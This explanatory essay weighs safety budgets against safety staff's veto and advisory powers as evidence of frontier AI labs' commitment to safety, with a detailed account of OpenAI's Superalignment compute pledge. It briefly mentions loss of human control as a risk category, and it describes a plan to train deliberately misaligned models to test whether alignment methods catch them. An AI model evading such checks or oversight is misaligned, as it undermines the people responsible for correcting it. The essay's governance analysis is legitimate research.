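# Safety staff's decision authority versus safety budgets as evidence of an AI lab's commitment

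## Safety budgets, decision rights and what counts as commitment

Frontier AI developers, or labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each lab employs safety staff who find, measure or reduce the risks of its own models. The executives who decide on releases are usually not among them. Regulators, investors, customers and job applicants all try to judge from outside how seriously a lab takes safety. They can look at the resources the lab gives its safety staff and at the decisions those staff can make, though neither can be reduced to a single quantity.

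### From training to release

A safety team starts work before the model exists with threat modelling, which means working out who or what could cause severe harm with such a model, and by which steps. The team then builds tests for those steps. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, names four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model. For most of these it describes tiers of ability. For biological and chemical weapons, a model in the middle tier could help someone with only basic technical training make a known threat, while a model in the top tier could help an expert develop a new threat.

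Testing starts with cheap methods and moves to expensive ones. A low score on an automated test can show that a model has not reached a tier, but a high score does not prove that it has, so the staff turn to human experts who attack the model (red-teaming) and to outside evaluators. The last step is a judgement, and OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold merely because nobody could rule it out. It also treats the results of any one round of testing as a lower bound on the model's ability, since users may later find ways to get more out of it.

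If the risk is too high, the lab adds safeguards and the team measures again. Finally, someone writes down why the remaining risk is acceptable. The fullest form of this document is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a specified activity is safe enough to proceed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that engineers designed safety cases for mature technologies, and that they cannot rule out a risk nobody has thought of.

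Someone at the lab has to approve a model at least three times. The first decision is whether to start a training run, or to continue one after a worrying result. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The second is whether to let the lab's own staff use the model. They often get the most advanced model first, and Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about how labs make this decision than about public releases. The third is whether to release the model to the public.

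OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, requires safeguards before deployment for any model that reaches "High" capability. A model that reaches "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) splits the danger from advanced AI into two parts. One comes with each gain in capability, because training a stronger model is itself dangerous. The other grows with each month that a model is in use. If that is right, the power to block public release does not reduce the danger from training or from internal use, which is a reason to keep the training decision separate.

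### What a safety budget contains

A safety budget is the money, people and computing power that a lab assigns to safety work. The money pays for salaries, outside testers and equipment. The number of safety staff matters, but so do their experience and whether they work on safety research or on fixing the next product. The computing power they have to train, test and run models limits the size of their experiments.

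Compute is the part of a safety budget that the rest of the company also wants. Gan describes three uses that compete for the same chips: research that makes models more capable, research that makes them safer, and service to paying customers. His scenario assumes a starting split of 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers, but these figures were not measured at any lab.

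The available figures are incomplete. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to its accounts as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Of that, $2.38 billion went on serving customers and an estimated $5.93 billion or more on training, research and internal use. The company does not disclose how it decides the split. Its draft prospectus gave no figure for safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In a blog post, however, the company said that safety received 6 percent of its compute for AI research and development in a sample week in July, and 12 percent of the compute for AI-driven research and development.

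The meaning of a safety budget percentage depends on its base. If about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute goes to research and internal use, then 6 percent of research compute is about 4 percent of the total, assuming that the July week was typical and that both documents define research the same way. The percentage also depends on what counts as safety. Gan notes that safety research is hard to tell from capability research and that legitimate safety work can advance capability. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it less dangerous in some ways but also easier to sell.

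The safety budget a lab announces can differ from what its staff actually receive. The wording of a promise can matter as much as its size. In Gan's scenario, a lab's compute doubles every six months, so a safety team with a constant 5 percent share has twice as much compute after half a year. If the lab instead promised a tenth of the compute it held on the day of the announcement, that amount would be a fortieth of its total a year later. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent to one safety team referred to the compute it had secured to date. Checking whether a lab has delivered on any pledge requires internal records of who used which chips, which labs do not normally publish.

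### Grades of decision authority

Decision authority is the right to decide whether and when a lab trains a model, uses it internally or releases it. Safety staff can have more or less of this authority.

At the lowest level of decision authority, safety staff see the plans and test results but have no say in what follows. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to seat outside evaluators inside the company with the access of an employee, which puts them in roughly this position. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) object in *Who Can Say No?* that such people can look and warn but cannot stop anything.

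At the next level of authority, safety staff advise. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of safety leaders, reviews safeguards and makes recommendations. OpenAI says these range from approving a deployment to requesting further evaluation or stronger protections. The company's leadership then decides, so even a firm request for more time is only advice.

A power to delay is different, because the work stops whether or not the executives agree. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the andon cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker can pull to halt the factory, and nobody may punish them for it. The cord gives the worker time to deal with a fault, but no say in what the factory makes. The equivalent in a lab would be an evaluator who can hold a launch until a test is finished but cannot cancel the launch over the result.

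A veto is a right to stop an action that others at the same level cannot set aside, though superiors may be able to. Suppose a head of safety can block any product manager's launch, but the chief executive can overrule the block. This power resembles advice, except that if the chief executive does nothing, a veto stops the launch until somebody senior puts their name to an override, whereas a launch can go ahead despite an adviser's objection. Descriptions of real arrangements blur this distinction. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a report on the framework that OpenAI adopted in December 2023, describes a chief executive who appoints the SAG's members for year-long terms and can override the group, although the group's formal output was only a recommendation.

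The strongest form of decision authority is a veto that superiors cannot override. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the poll before a rocket launch, in which every station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the launch, without the objector having to persuade anyone.

Two other powers are independent of these grades, and the first is control over release timing. A safety team may have a strong say over safeguards, but if the company fixes the launch date before testing begins, the team can object only to problems it has had time to find. Rosenbacke and colleagues want labs to publish how long each model took to build, how long an independent team took to check it, and a rule, set in advance, for what must be complete before the next step.

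The other is access to the chief executive and the board. Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) explains that non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. Schuett proposes a team that reports directly to the board and assesses how far directors can trust management's account of the risks. Such a team has no veto, but it could change a decision that a higher-ranking colleague with less access could not. At OpenAI, a concern might go to the board-level Safety and Security Committee (SSC). OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee of the board. The committee's existence does not show whether safety staff can reach it without going through the executives they disagree with.

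### Formal and real authority

The person with the written right to decide may have little control over what happens. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their theory, information determines whether someone with formal authority also has real authority.

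Their model has a superior and a subordinate who must choose among projects whose payoffs neither knows at first. Each can put effort into learning the payoffs, and the superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. Their interests partly overlap. The superior would make a profit B from her own favourite project and expects only a fraction α of that from the subordinate's favourite.

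The superior holds the formal right. If she has learned the payoffs, she picks her favourite, whatever the subordinate recommends. If she has learned nothing and he is informed, she approves his proposal, because a blind choice of her own could turn out far worse. If both are ignorant, nothing goes ahead. Her expected payoff is therefore

u = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where g(E) is what her own investigation costs her. The middle term covers the cases in which the subordinate has real authority. Suppose, with invented numbers, that E is 0.2 and e is 0.8. His choice then prevails 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), though no rule gives him the right to decide anything. If the superior studies harder and E rises to 0.7, his share drops to 24 percent, and the rules are exactly what they were.

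In this theory, a subordinate gains real authority when his superior has too many matters to look into each one, or when a decision is too urgent for her to investigate. But the more often she is informed and overrules him, the less reason he has to find anything out. She can solve this by giving him a right that she cannot take back, so that he decides even when she knows as much as he does, but she then loses control. In these terms, the veto that superiors cannot override transfers formal authority, while every lower grade leaves it with the executives.

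In an AI lab, the superior could be the chief executive and the subordinate the head of safety. An executive who cannot interpret the results of a biological-weapons test has good reason to follow the people who can, so a purely advisory group might in practice decide a great deal. But an executive who has studied the results, or believes he has, may decide for himself.

Aghion and Tirole's model fits an AI lab imperfectly. Its superior listens to one subordinate, whereas a lab's chief executive also hears from a product team that wants to launch. The chief executive may rubber-stamp that team's proposal instead of the safety staff's. In the model, nothing goes ahead if nobody is informed, but a lab with rivals and an announced launch date may launch anyway.

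All this makes a lab's record hard for outsiders to interpret. If leadership accepts every recommendation from its safety group, it may be deferring to the group, or the group may be recommending only what leadership will accept. Counting stops does not resolve the ambiguity. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that frequent stops can mean either vigilant supervision or weak controls earlier on. They would rather know how many decisions changed after being challenged, and whether anyone has ever used or tested the power to stop.

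### Commitment

Commitment means a lab's readiness to give something up, such as time or revenue, to reduce risk. Both budgets and decision rights can require such a sacrifice. Anthropic has told investors that customers want more compute than it can supply, so it could probably have sold the compute it uses for safety research. Holding back a model is also expensive. According to The Indian Express, the company's draft prospectus presents a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as necessary to remain competitive.

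Outsiders have to infer a lab's commitment to safety because they can observe it only when safety requires a sacrifice. If a lab's safety staff have never wanted to stop a launch, its record doesn't show whether the lab would be willing to stop one. Written promises provide only limited evidence. Schuett argues that because a pause would be extremely costly, the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that their safeguards are adequate. A lab could therefore follow the letter of its policy for years without making any sacrifice.

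So outsiders look for costly signals, acts that an uncommitted lab would find too expensive to imitate. But these acts can have other motives. Anthropic's delayed training run presumably cost it something, but tighter security also protects trade secrets, and a lab that cared only about those might have waited too. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the same prospectus and concluded that the company was playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. That may be a fair reading, though the company may have played this down because a prospectus is written for the investors who would bear those costs.

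## The arguments for authority and for budgets as the better evidence

A lab can sacrifice a great deal and still reveal little about its commitment. The economist Michael Spence explained why in 1973 with a model of job applicants, which *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) summarises. An employer cannot observe ability, so it offers a high wage to applicants above a certain level of education and a low wage to the rest. Able applicants get the education and the others don't, provided that the less able would have to spend sufficiently more money or effort on it. If everyone had to spend the same, the employer could learn nothing about ability from a diploma.

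The size of a lab's sacrifice therefore matters less than whether an uncommitted lab would find the same sacrifice harder to bear. Suppose postponing a launch costs any lab $100 million in revenue. Only a lab that cares about the risk gets something it values in return. Spending $100 million on safety research distinguishes committed labs from uncommitted ones in the same way, but only if the uncommitted labs don't get the money back through a better product or good publicity.

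In a 2023 brief on how governments and companies can make their intentions believable, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorted costly signals in AI by when the sender bears the cost. A public promise ties the sender's hands, and the sender bears a cost only if it breaks the promise. Testing facilities are a sunk cost, borne at the start. Sustained verification, such as accounting for the chips in a data centre, brings costs in instalments. Reducible costs are borne up front but may be recovered later, and CSET's examples include investment in more interpretable models. Under this scheme, an announced safety budget and a written veto are the same kind of signal because both are promises, while much safety research has reducible costs.

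### The case for authority

A veto matters exactly when safety and revenue conflict, and only then can an observer see who has the power. If a model is safe and will sell, the safety staff and the product team both want to launch it, so it makes no difference which of them decides.

A safety budget is different because a lab can spend it without ever having that disagreement. The lab could pay a hundred researchers to write excellent papers on how models represent concepts and still release every model on the date the product team picked. The papers might be valuable, but no launch decision would depend on them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes a similar situation. It credits the frontier labs with investing more in safety infrastructure than any law required. But the same labs define what safety means, evaluate themselves against their own standards and interpret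 the results, and they do not have to justify their decisions to any outside forum.

The cost of using authority is also hard to recover. A lab that funds research into reliability may earn the money back from customers, but customers who go to a rival during a two-month delay may not return. This is probably the best argument for treating a stop as strong evidence of commitment.

One weakness of this argument is that a company can also benefit from holding back a model. In April 2026 Anthropic published a report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities that it had decided not to release to the public. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company instead gave access to selected partners so that defenders could get ahead of attackers. A research centre at Fudan University is sceptical of Anthropic's policy record in general, which it sees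 as a long effort to build a safety narrative that strengthens the company's market position. Restraint is also becoming less distinctive. CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026) cites a TIME report that leading companies increasingly restrict access to their most capable models. And a decision by leadership to withhold a model is some evidence about the leadership, but it doesn't show whether the safety staff could have forced that decision.

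Authority is most convincing when the lab can't take it back. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries, distinguishes costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees", actions that make it difficult or impossible to break the promise afterward. The equivalent for a lab would be a contract that lets an outsider halt a launch, which Rosenbacke and colleagues propose. In October 2026, they knew of no lab that had described who outside the company could stop anything.

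### The case for budgets

The simplest argument for budgets is that people can count them. Gan cites research finding that compute is detectable and quantifiable, that chips can be monitored to verify compliance with rules on large training runs, and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track how far AI systems are taking over AI research, rates headcount and the distribution of compute as relatively straightforward for a company to measure. It also suggests that outsiders could estimate both from public sources. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) proposes that companies disclose their compute spending every quarter, divided among the stages of training, safety work and service to users.

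An auditor would still have to decide what counts as safety research, which Gan considers harder than counting the chips. But the auditor and the lab could argue over specific entries in a ledger. A regulator could also enforce a spending figure, while nobody could write a comparable figure for how much say the head of safety should have. Bengio and colleagues, whom Gan cites, call for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

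Budgets also pay for the evidence that safety staff need to use their authority. In December 2023, OpenAI published a policy of testing its frontier models at every doubling of effective compute during training. Anthropic had promised a test at every fourfold increase. A training run that raised effective compute sixteenfold would need four rounds of tests under OpenAI's rule and two under Anthropic's. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that pushing a model to its limits each time is neither fast nor cheap.

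A head of safety with a veto but no testers or chips could block a launch only on suspicion, which would give the chief executive a defensible reason to override the veto. A well-equipped adviser without a veto might have more influence, because superiors who lack information tend to follow subordinates who have it.

American prosecutors consider both resources and power when they decide how much credit to give a company for its compliance department, the staff responsible for keeping it within the law. The law firm Mayer Brown (2020) reported that the Justice Department had changed its guidance that year. Prosecutors had previously asked whether a company was implementing its compliance programme effectively, but would now ask whether the programme was "adequately resourced and empowered to function effectively". The September 2024 edition, as reproduced by the software vendor NAVEX, contains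 the same question. A programme fails this test if its compliance officer can block a deal but has no staff to read the contracts, or has a large staff but can be ignored by the sales department.

The last argument for budgets is that a company can grant a veto on paper without giving anything up. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or significantly costly. Most written vetoes would probably not meet that definition, since the executives who put a veto into company policy can usually remove it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria and found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. They add that when a company publishes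 no log of its changes, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision is sensible or weakens a commitment without good reason.

If a lab gives up nothing by putting a veto in writing, though, it is odd that so few have written a clear one. Stelling and colleagues report that the policies don't make clear who has the final decision or a right of veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Putting commitments in writing may have a downside after all. They note that SB 53, a Californian law, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own policy, although nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. Executives may also like to keep their options open, or perhaps nobody has pressed them. In any case, a fine of that size is small beside the revenue at stake in a delayed launch, so a written veto remains weak evidence.

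The same goes for announcing a budget. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) observes that everyone would like the benefits of making a commitment without the burden of following through. It suggests paying less attention to explicit commitments and more to the signals organisations give off in their ordinary work. Such signals would include records of who used which chips and of who objected to what.

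### Checking that authority is real

Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a test for claims about who controls a lab's decisions, designed so that a communications department could not write the answers. An answer must name the person who owns the decision, because a committee or a job title cannot explain itself afterwards. It must give the date the arrangement took or will take effect, and a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions staff challenged or how long the checking took. It must also describe a stop that someone has used, or has tested in front of independent observers.

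A lab that has never stopped anything can still pass by admitting it. Under this test, the statement "we have not yet stopped anything" counts for more than a description of a process. A policy that leaves final decisions to "Leadership", as OpenAI's does, fails on the first item, however good the process behind it may be.

They also warn that "a count of stops is not a score", and they would rather count changed decisions. A lab could raise its count of stops by scheduling doubtful launches and then canceling them, or lower it by discouraging objections.

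The test is well suited to detecting a paper veto, since every item except the date is hard to supply if the power is fictional. But no one has tried it on a lab, and three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. They also expect labs to game a related measure, the published figures for time spent building and checking each model, as soon as it matters. Labs would presumably game counts of challenges too, unless an outsider kept the records.

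### Whether a veto changes who gets the job

Besides the Safety Advisory Group and the leadership, OpenAI's policy of December 2023 gave roles to two other groups: a Preparedness team, which did the technical work, and the board, which could reverse the leadership's decisions. Zvi welcomed the board's power but worried that the structure treated a decision to halt exactly like a decision to proceed. He would have required all four groups to sign off on a risky deployment, or on continuing to develop a model past a checkpoint, so that any one of them could block it. He would also have given each group a button to halt things in an emergency until there was time to think. (He believes that such an arrangement would have prevented the launch of the space shuttle Challenger.)

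In a review titled *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the forum writer Akash made the narrower proposal of giving the chair of the Safety Advisory Group and the head of the Preparedness team a veto each. A commenter replied that this was less obviously good than it looked, because executives will choose more carefully if the person they appoint can block them. Adding a veto could therefore lead them to appoint a different person. If the person they would have appointed without a veto understood more, or was more cautious or independent, the lab may be safer with somebody who spots problems and has to persuade others than with somebody who could veto but notices nothing.

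The objection is strongest when the executives a veto would restrain also choose who holds it. This was true of the two vetoes that Zvi and Akash both wanted to add at OpenAI, one for the Safety Advisory Group and one for the Preparedness team. Under the 2023 framework, the chief executive appointed the advisory group's members, and the Preparedness team's members were employees. Of Zvi's four groups, only the board was formally above the chief executive, and it could already reverse decisions.

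Several vetoes might still be better than one, as long as the holders don't all miss the same dangers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three reviewing bodies are each made up of rather compliant people, and each has only a 30 percent chance of blocking a dangerous launch. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one blocks it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. If one executive picked all three for the same agreeable temperament, they would tend to miss the same things, and the chance would fall back towards 30 percent. Extra vetoes also block more safe launches. If each body has a 10 percent chance of wrongly blocking a safe launch, three independent bodies would block about 27 percent of safe launches. Zvi answers that people can disagree with a decision without treating every disagreement as grounds for a veto.

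The objection also makes the doubtful assumption that labs which refuse to grant a veto will generally get wiser, more independent advisers. An executive who avoids strong-minded veto holders has some reason to avoid strong-minded advisers too, because an adviser's written warning can embarrass the executive later.

Cautious candidates may also turn down a post that has no power. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, writes that he was uncomfortable that the chief executive remained the main decision maker and could override the Safety Advisory Group. He eventually resigned, though he gives other reasons too.

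A company can keep selecting the members of a safety group after appointing them, by removing those who dissent. Saunders points out that OpenAI could have fired a dissenting member of the group and then used an exit agreement to stop that person from talking to the public or the government. He acknowledges that the company has since taken steps to undo those agreements, but it did so only after they came to light and people inside and outside the company applied pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask who can fire a supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. If the chief executive does both, giving the supervisor a veto adds little.

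Zvi's proposal still holds despite the selection objection, but outsiders should also consider who holds the veto and how hard that person is to dismiss. A new veto is weak evidence when it comes with a new post and a new appointee. Giving the same power to someone already known for objecting, and making that person hard to dismiss, is stronger evidence because an uncommitted lab would probably avoid it.

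### A worked example

Some arithmetic with invented figures makes it easier to compare these kinds of evidence.

Suppose an outsider starts from even odds that a lab is committed. For each sign, the outsider estimates the chance *a* of seeing it in a committed lab and the chance *b* of seeing it in an uncommitted one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a lab showing the sign is committed:

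P(committed | sign) = 0.5*a* / (0.5*a* + 0.5*b*) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

For an announced large budget, with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.5, the result is 0.8 / 1.3, or 62 percent.

| Sign | Chance in a committed lab | Chance in an uncommitted lab | Probability of commitment after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced large budget | 0.8 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Veto on paper | 0.7 | 0.5 | 58% |
| Audited, delivered budget | 0.7 | 0.2 | 78% |
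| Costly stop by safety staff | 0.3 | 0.05 | 86% |
| No such stop seen | 0.7 | 0.95 | 42% |

Evidence counts only by how much more likely it is in a committed lab than in an uncommitted one. Committed labs in this example announce large budgets more often than they stop launches, but uncommitted labs also announce them often, so an announcement moves the estimate by only 12 points. A costly stop is rare in any lab but six times as likely in a committed one. The announced budget and the veto that exists only on paper move the estimate by similarly small amounts, while the delivered budget and the exercised veto move it far more. In this example, whether the lab has acted matters more than whether the evidence concerns budgets or authority.

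The table leaves out how often each sign turns up. With these figures, 45 labs in 100 would pass an audit of their safety budget. The other 55 would fail it, and for those the probability of commitment drops to 0.3 / 1.1, or 27 percent. Only 17 or 18 labs in 100 would show a costly stop, and for the rest the estimate barely moves, from 50 to 42 percent. Averaged over all the labs, an audit shifts the outsider's estimate by 25 points, and a search for stops shifts it by 12.5. A stop is the stronger evidence when there is one, but an outsider who could ask for only one of the two should ask for the audit. (This assumes that committed labs would agree to an audit. If hardly any lab does, a missing audit says much less.)

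The result for stops is also sensitive to the smallest number in the table, the 0.05 chance of seeing a stop in an uncommitted lab. That chance might rise to 0.15 if holding back a model became good marketing, or simply normal practice. The probability of commitment after a stop would then be 0.3 / 0.45, or 67 percent, which is below the figure for an audited budget.

An audited budget and a costly stop can be stronger evidence together than either is alone. If they were independent, an outsider who started from even odds could multiply their likelihood ratios, 3.5 and 6, to get odds of 21 to 1, or about a 95 percent chance that the lab is committed. They are unlikely to be independent, because a well-funded safety team has more chances to find a reason to stop, so the true figure would be lower. An outsider should be equally cautious about combining a budget and a veto that a lab announces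 in the same press release.

### How to read an unused veto

Seeing no stop lowers the estimate only slightly, because 70 percent of the committed labs in the example would show none either. A veto can go unused because the safety staff know that trying to use it would fail or end their careers. It can also go unused because the models were safe enough, or because the staff found the problems months before launch and persuaded the engineers to fix them, perhaps because everyone knew that a veto was possible.

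That last explanation has some merit. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on a theory of regulation in which mild measures work only if people believe that stronger ones will follow. They say bank supervisors use their lesser powers a thousand times for every time they use the strongest one. But they also mention the Swiss supervisor that worried about Credit Suisse for years and never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a supervisor has never needed its strongest power or has been afraid to use it.

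Prosecutors have faced a similar difficulty, and their questions suggest what to record. According to a copy of the Justice Department's guidance, *Evaluation of Corp. Compliance Programs*, they ask whether compliance staff raised concerns in the area where the wrongdoing occurred, and how the company responded. They also ask whether the company stopped, modified or more closely examined any deals as a result, which is useful because a count of vetoes leaves out modified deals. Finally, they ask who decided on the pay, hiring and dismissal of compliance officers.

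A lab could keep an equivalent record for each model. It would list every objection with its date, the stage of development, the evidence behind it, the person who decided, and what changed. It would also give a written reason for every override. Rosenbacke and colleagues insist that staff object before the decision, because a lab that logs a complaint afterwards can appear to have listened. They would keep the objectors' names out of the public summary to protect junior staff.

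If authority is weak, a record of the staff's objections should show that they changed nothing, and perhaps that their number declined as people gave up. If problems were fixed early, the record would show many objections long before launch, followed by changed plans, and few objections near the end. If the models were safe, there would be few objections at any stage, and outside testers with enough time and access would also find little. If the staff raised few objections and outsiders then found serious problems, the staff either lacked the means to look or did not want to. The budget helps distinguish between these two explanations, because a large team that ran all its tests has less excuse for staying silent than three people without computing chips.

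A lab with no stops to report could also test its veto in a drill. OpenAI's 2023 policy committed the company to safety drills at least once a year, and Akash wanted them monthly, or five times a year at first. A drill in which the head of safety halts a mock launch while outsiders watch would satisfy the last item in the test that Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed. It would show whether the order reaches the right people and whether they obey it. It would not show how the chief executive would react to a real halt, because nobody loses revenue in a drill.

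## OpenAI's Superalignment team and the promised 20% of compute

OpenAI's pledge of compute to its Superalignment team is a rare case where outsiders know something about both the safety budget a lab announced and what its staff received. The company started the team on 5 July 2023 to prepare for superintelligence, a hypothetical AI much smarter than any human. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it had no way to steer or control such a system and gave itself four years to find one. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment (research on making AI systems follow human intentions).

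### The announcement

The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then run it on vast amounts of compute. To do this, it would train AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems, and automate the search for bad behaviour and for worrying signs in models' internal workings. It would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose to test whether its methods caught them, which is expensive because the company cannot sell those models.

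In the opening paragraph of its announcement, OpenAI said it was starting the team "and dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said it was dedicating this compute "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the new team its main bet in basic research but also expected many other teams to contribute. It did not say how much compute anyone would get in a given year or who would decide.

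According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike said most of the previous alignment team had joined the new one. The promised 20 percent may therefore have included compute they were already using.

OpenAI probably got credit for more than it had offered, because people repeated its pledge without the words "to date", which limited it to compute the company had already secured. The South China Morning Post wrote of 20 percent of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips the company had yet to buy. Leike himself wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount". After the team had gone, Lawfare described a promise of 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources and called it "not a trivial commitment" for a company whose main expense was computing power.

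### The refused requests

Most of what outsiders know about the next ten months comes from *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an investigation Fortune published on 21 May 2024. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment.

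The team got its compute from the company's regular budget, these sources said, and OpenAI reassessed that budget every quarter. Researchers who needed more chips between quarterly meetings could request extra capacity, which staff called "flex" compute. The Superalignment team's superiors routinely refused its requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati replied to Kahn.

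In December 2023 the team did publish experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute had held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's problems with compute started. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned after the staff rebelled. Sutskever lost his board seat and never came back to work, though he did not formally leave until the following May. Five sources said the problems got worse after this, because Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to secure its share of compute. Another said they had existed from the beginning.

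If the five sources are right, the team's compute depended on one man's standing with his colleagues. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he had some real authority over the allocation but no formal authority. He lost the real authority in a dispute about something else, while the public pledge did not change. If the sixth source is right, even a co-founder in good standing could not get the company to deliver the promised compute.

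All of these sources were anonymous, and people close to a team that has lost an internal fight may remember its treatment as worse than it was. But they were taking a risk by talking. Some feared for their jobs, and others for their equity, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed the company to take back shares that former employees had already earned if they criticised it. Altman said that he had not known about this provision and was embarrassed by it, and that the company had never used it. Part of the sources' account also matches what Leike said under his own name.

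### The resignations and the end of the team

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, a day after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model. Leike resigned immediately afterwards. Fortune (2024) noted that at least three other people had already left that year: Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking information. The July 2023 announcement had listed Aschenbrenner as a contributor.

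Sutskever said publicly that he was confident OpenAI would build AI "that is both safe and beneficial" (Fortune, 2024). This is weak evidence of what he thought about the pledge, since OpenAI's exit agreements gave departing employees a strong incentive to be polite.

Leike gave his reasons for resigning on X on 17 May, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. He also said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In a passage quoted by The Blaze, he said OpenAI should put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and effects on society. OpenAI could have delivered all the promised compute without resolving that complaint, because Leike also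 wanted to change what the rest of the company worked on.

In *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, Palazzolo described Superalignment as a check on the researchers developing the company's AI. But OpenAI's announcement set up a research group without giving it power to delay or block a model, so even if the team saw itself as a check, it had little means of acting as one.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike on X, thanking him and agreeing that the company needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They described an approach that relied more on testing the models OpenAI was developing and less on theoretical work to make future models safe. The Decoder found the statement long and vague, and mentioned a theory that OpenAI had overestimated the risk from very advanced AI. Under that theory, the company would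 have denied the team resources because it no longer believed in the problem.

After Leike resigned, the company told the roughly 25 people left on the team that it was disbanding the group and giving them other jobs. Gizmodo (2024), relaying Wired, reported that John Schulman, another co-founder, would now lead research on the risks of more powerful models. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts", according to Engadget's *The OpenAI team tasked with protecting humanity is no more*. In Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said this change had begun "weeks ago". If so, OpenAI started dismantling the team while Sutskever and Leike still nominally led it, so their departure cannot fully explain why the team was disbanded.

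Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, thought the reorganisation might work out well, though he granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who work alongside the people building a model may find problems earlier, and they may get to use their colleagues' chips. But the reorganisation made the pledge harder for outsiders to check. Before May 2024, someone with access to the records could have compared one team's chip use with the promised 20 percent. Afterwards, they would have had to decide, project by project, which work inside a large research division counted as superintelligence alignment.

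OpenAI has since broken up other groups with similar purposes. It disbanded a seven-person mission alignment team created in September 2024, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. In August 2026 it dissolved the Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated OECD summary, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Reorganisations are common in fast-growing companies, and the work may well continue elsewhere, but a promise made to a team may not outlast it.

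### What 20 percent could mean

One of Kahn's sources said nobody gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, or 5 percent a year for four years. It could also have meant 1 or 2 percent for the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

The promise is ambiguous partly because "compute" can mean chips or the use of chips. If OpenAI promised a fifth of its July 2023 chips, the team should have had those chips for all four years. If it promised a fifth of the work those chips could do in one year, the team could have used it all in twelve months or spread it over four years.

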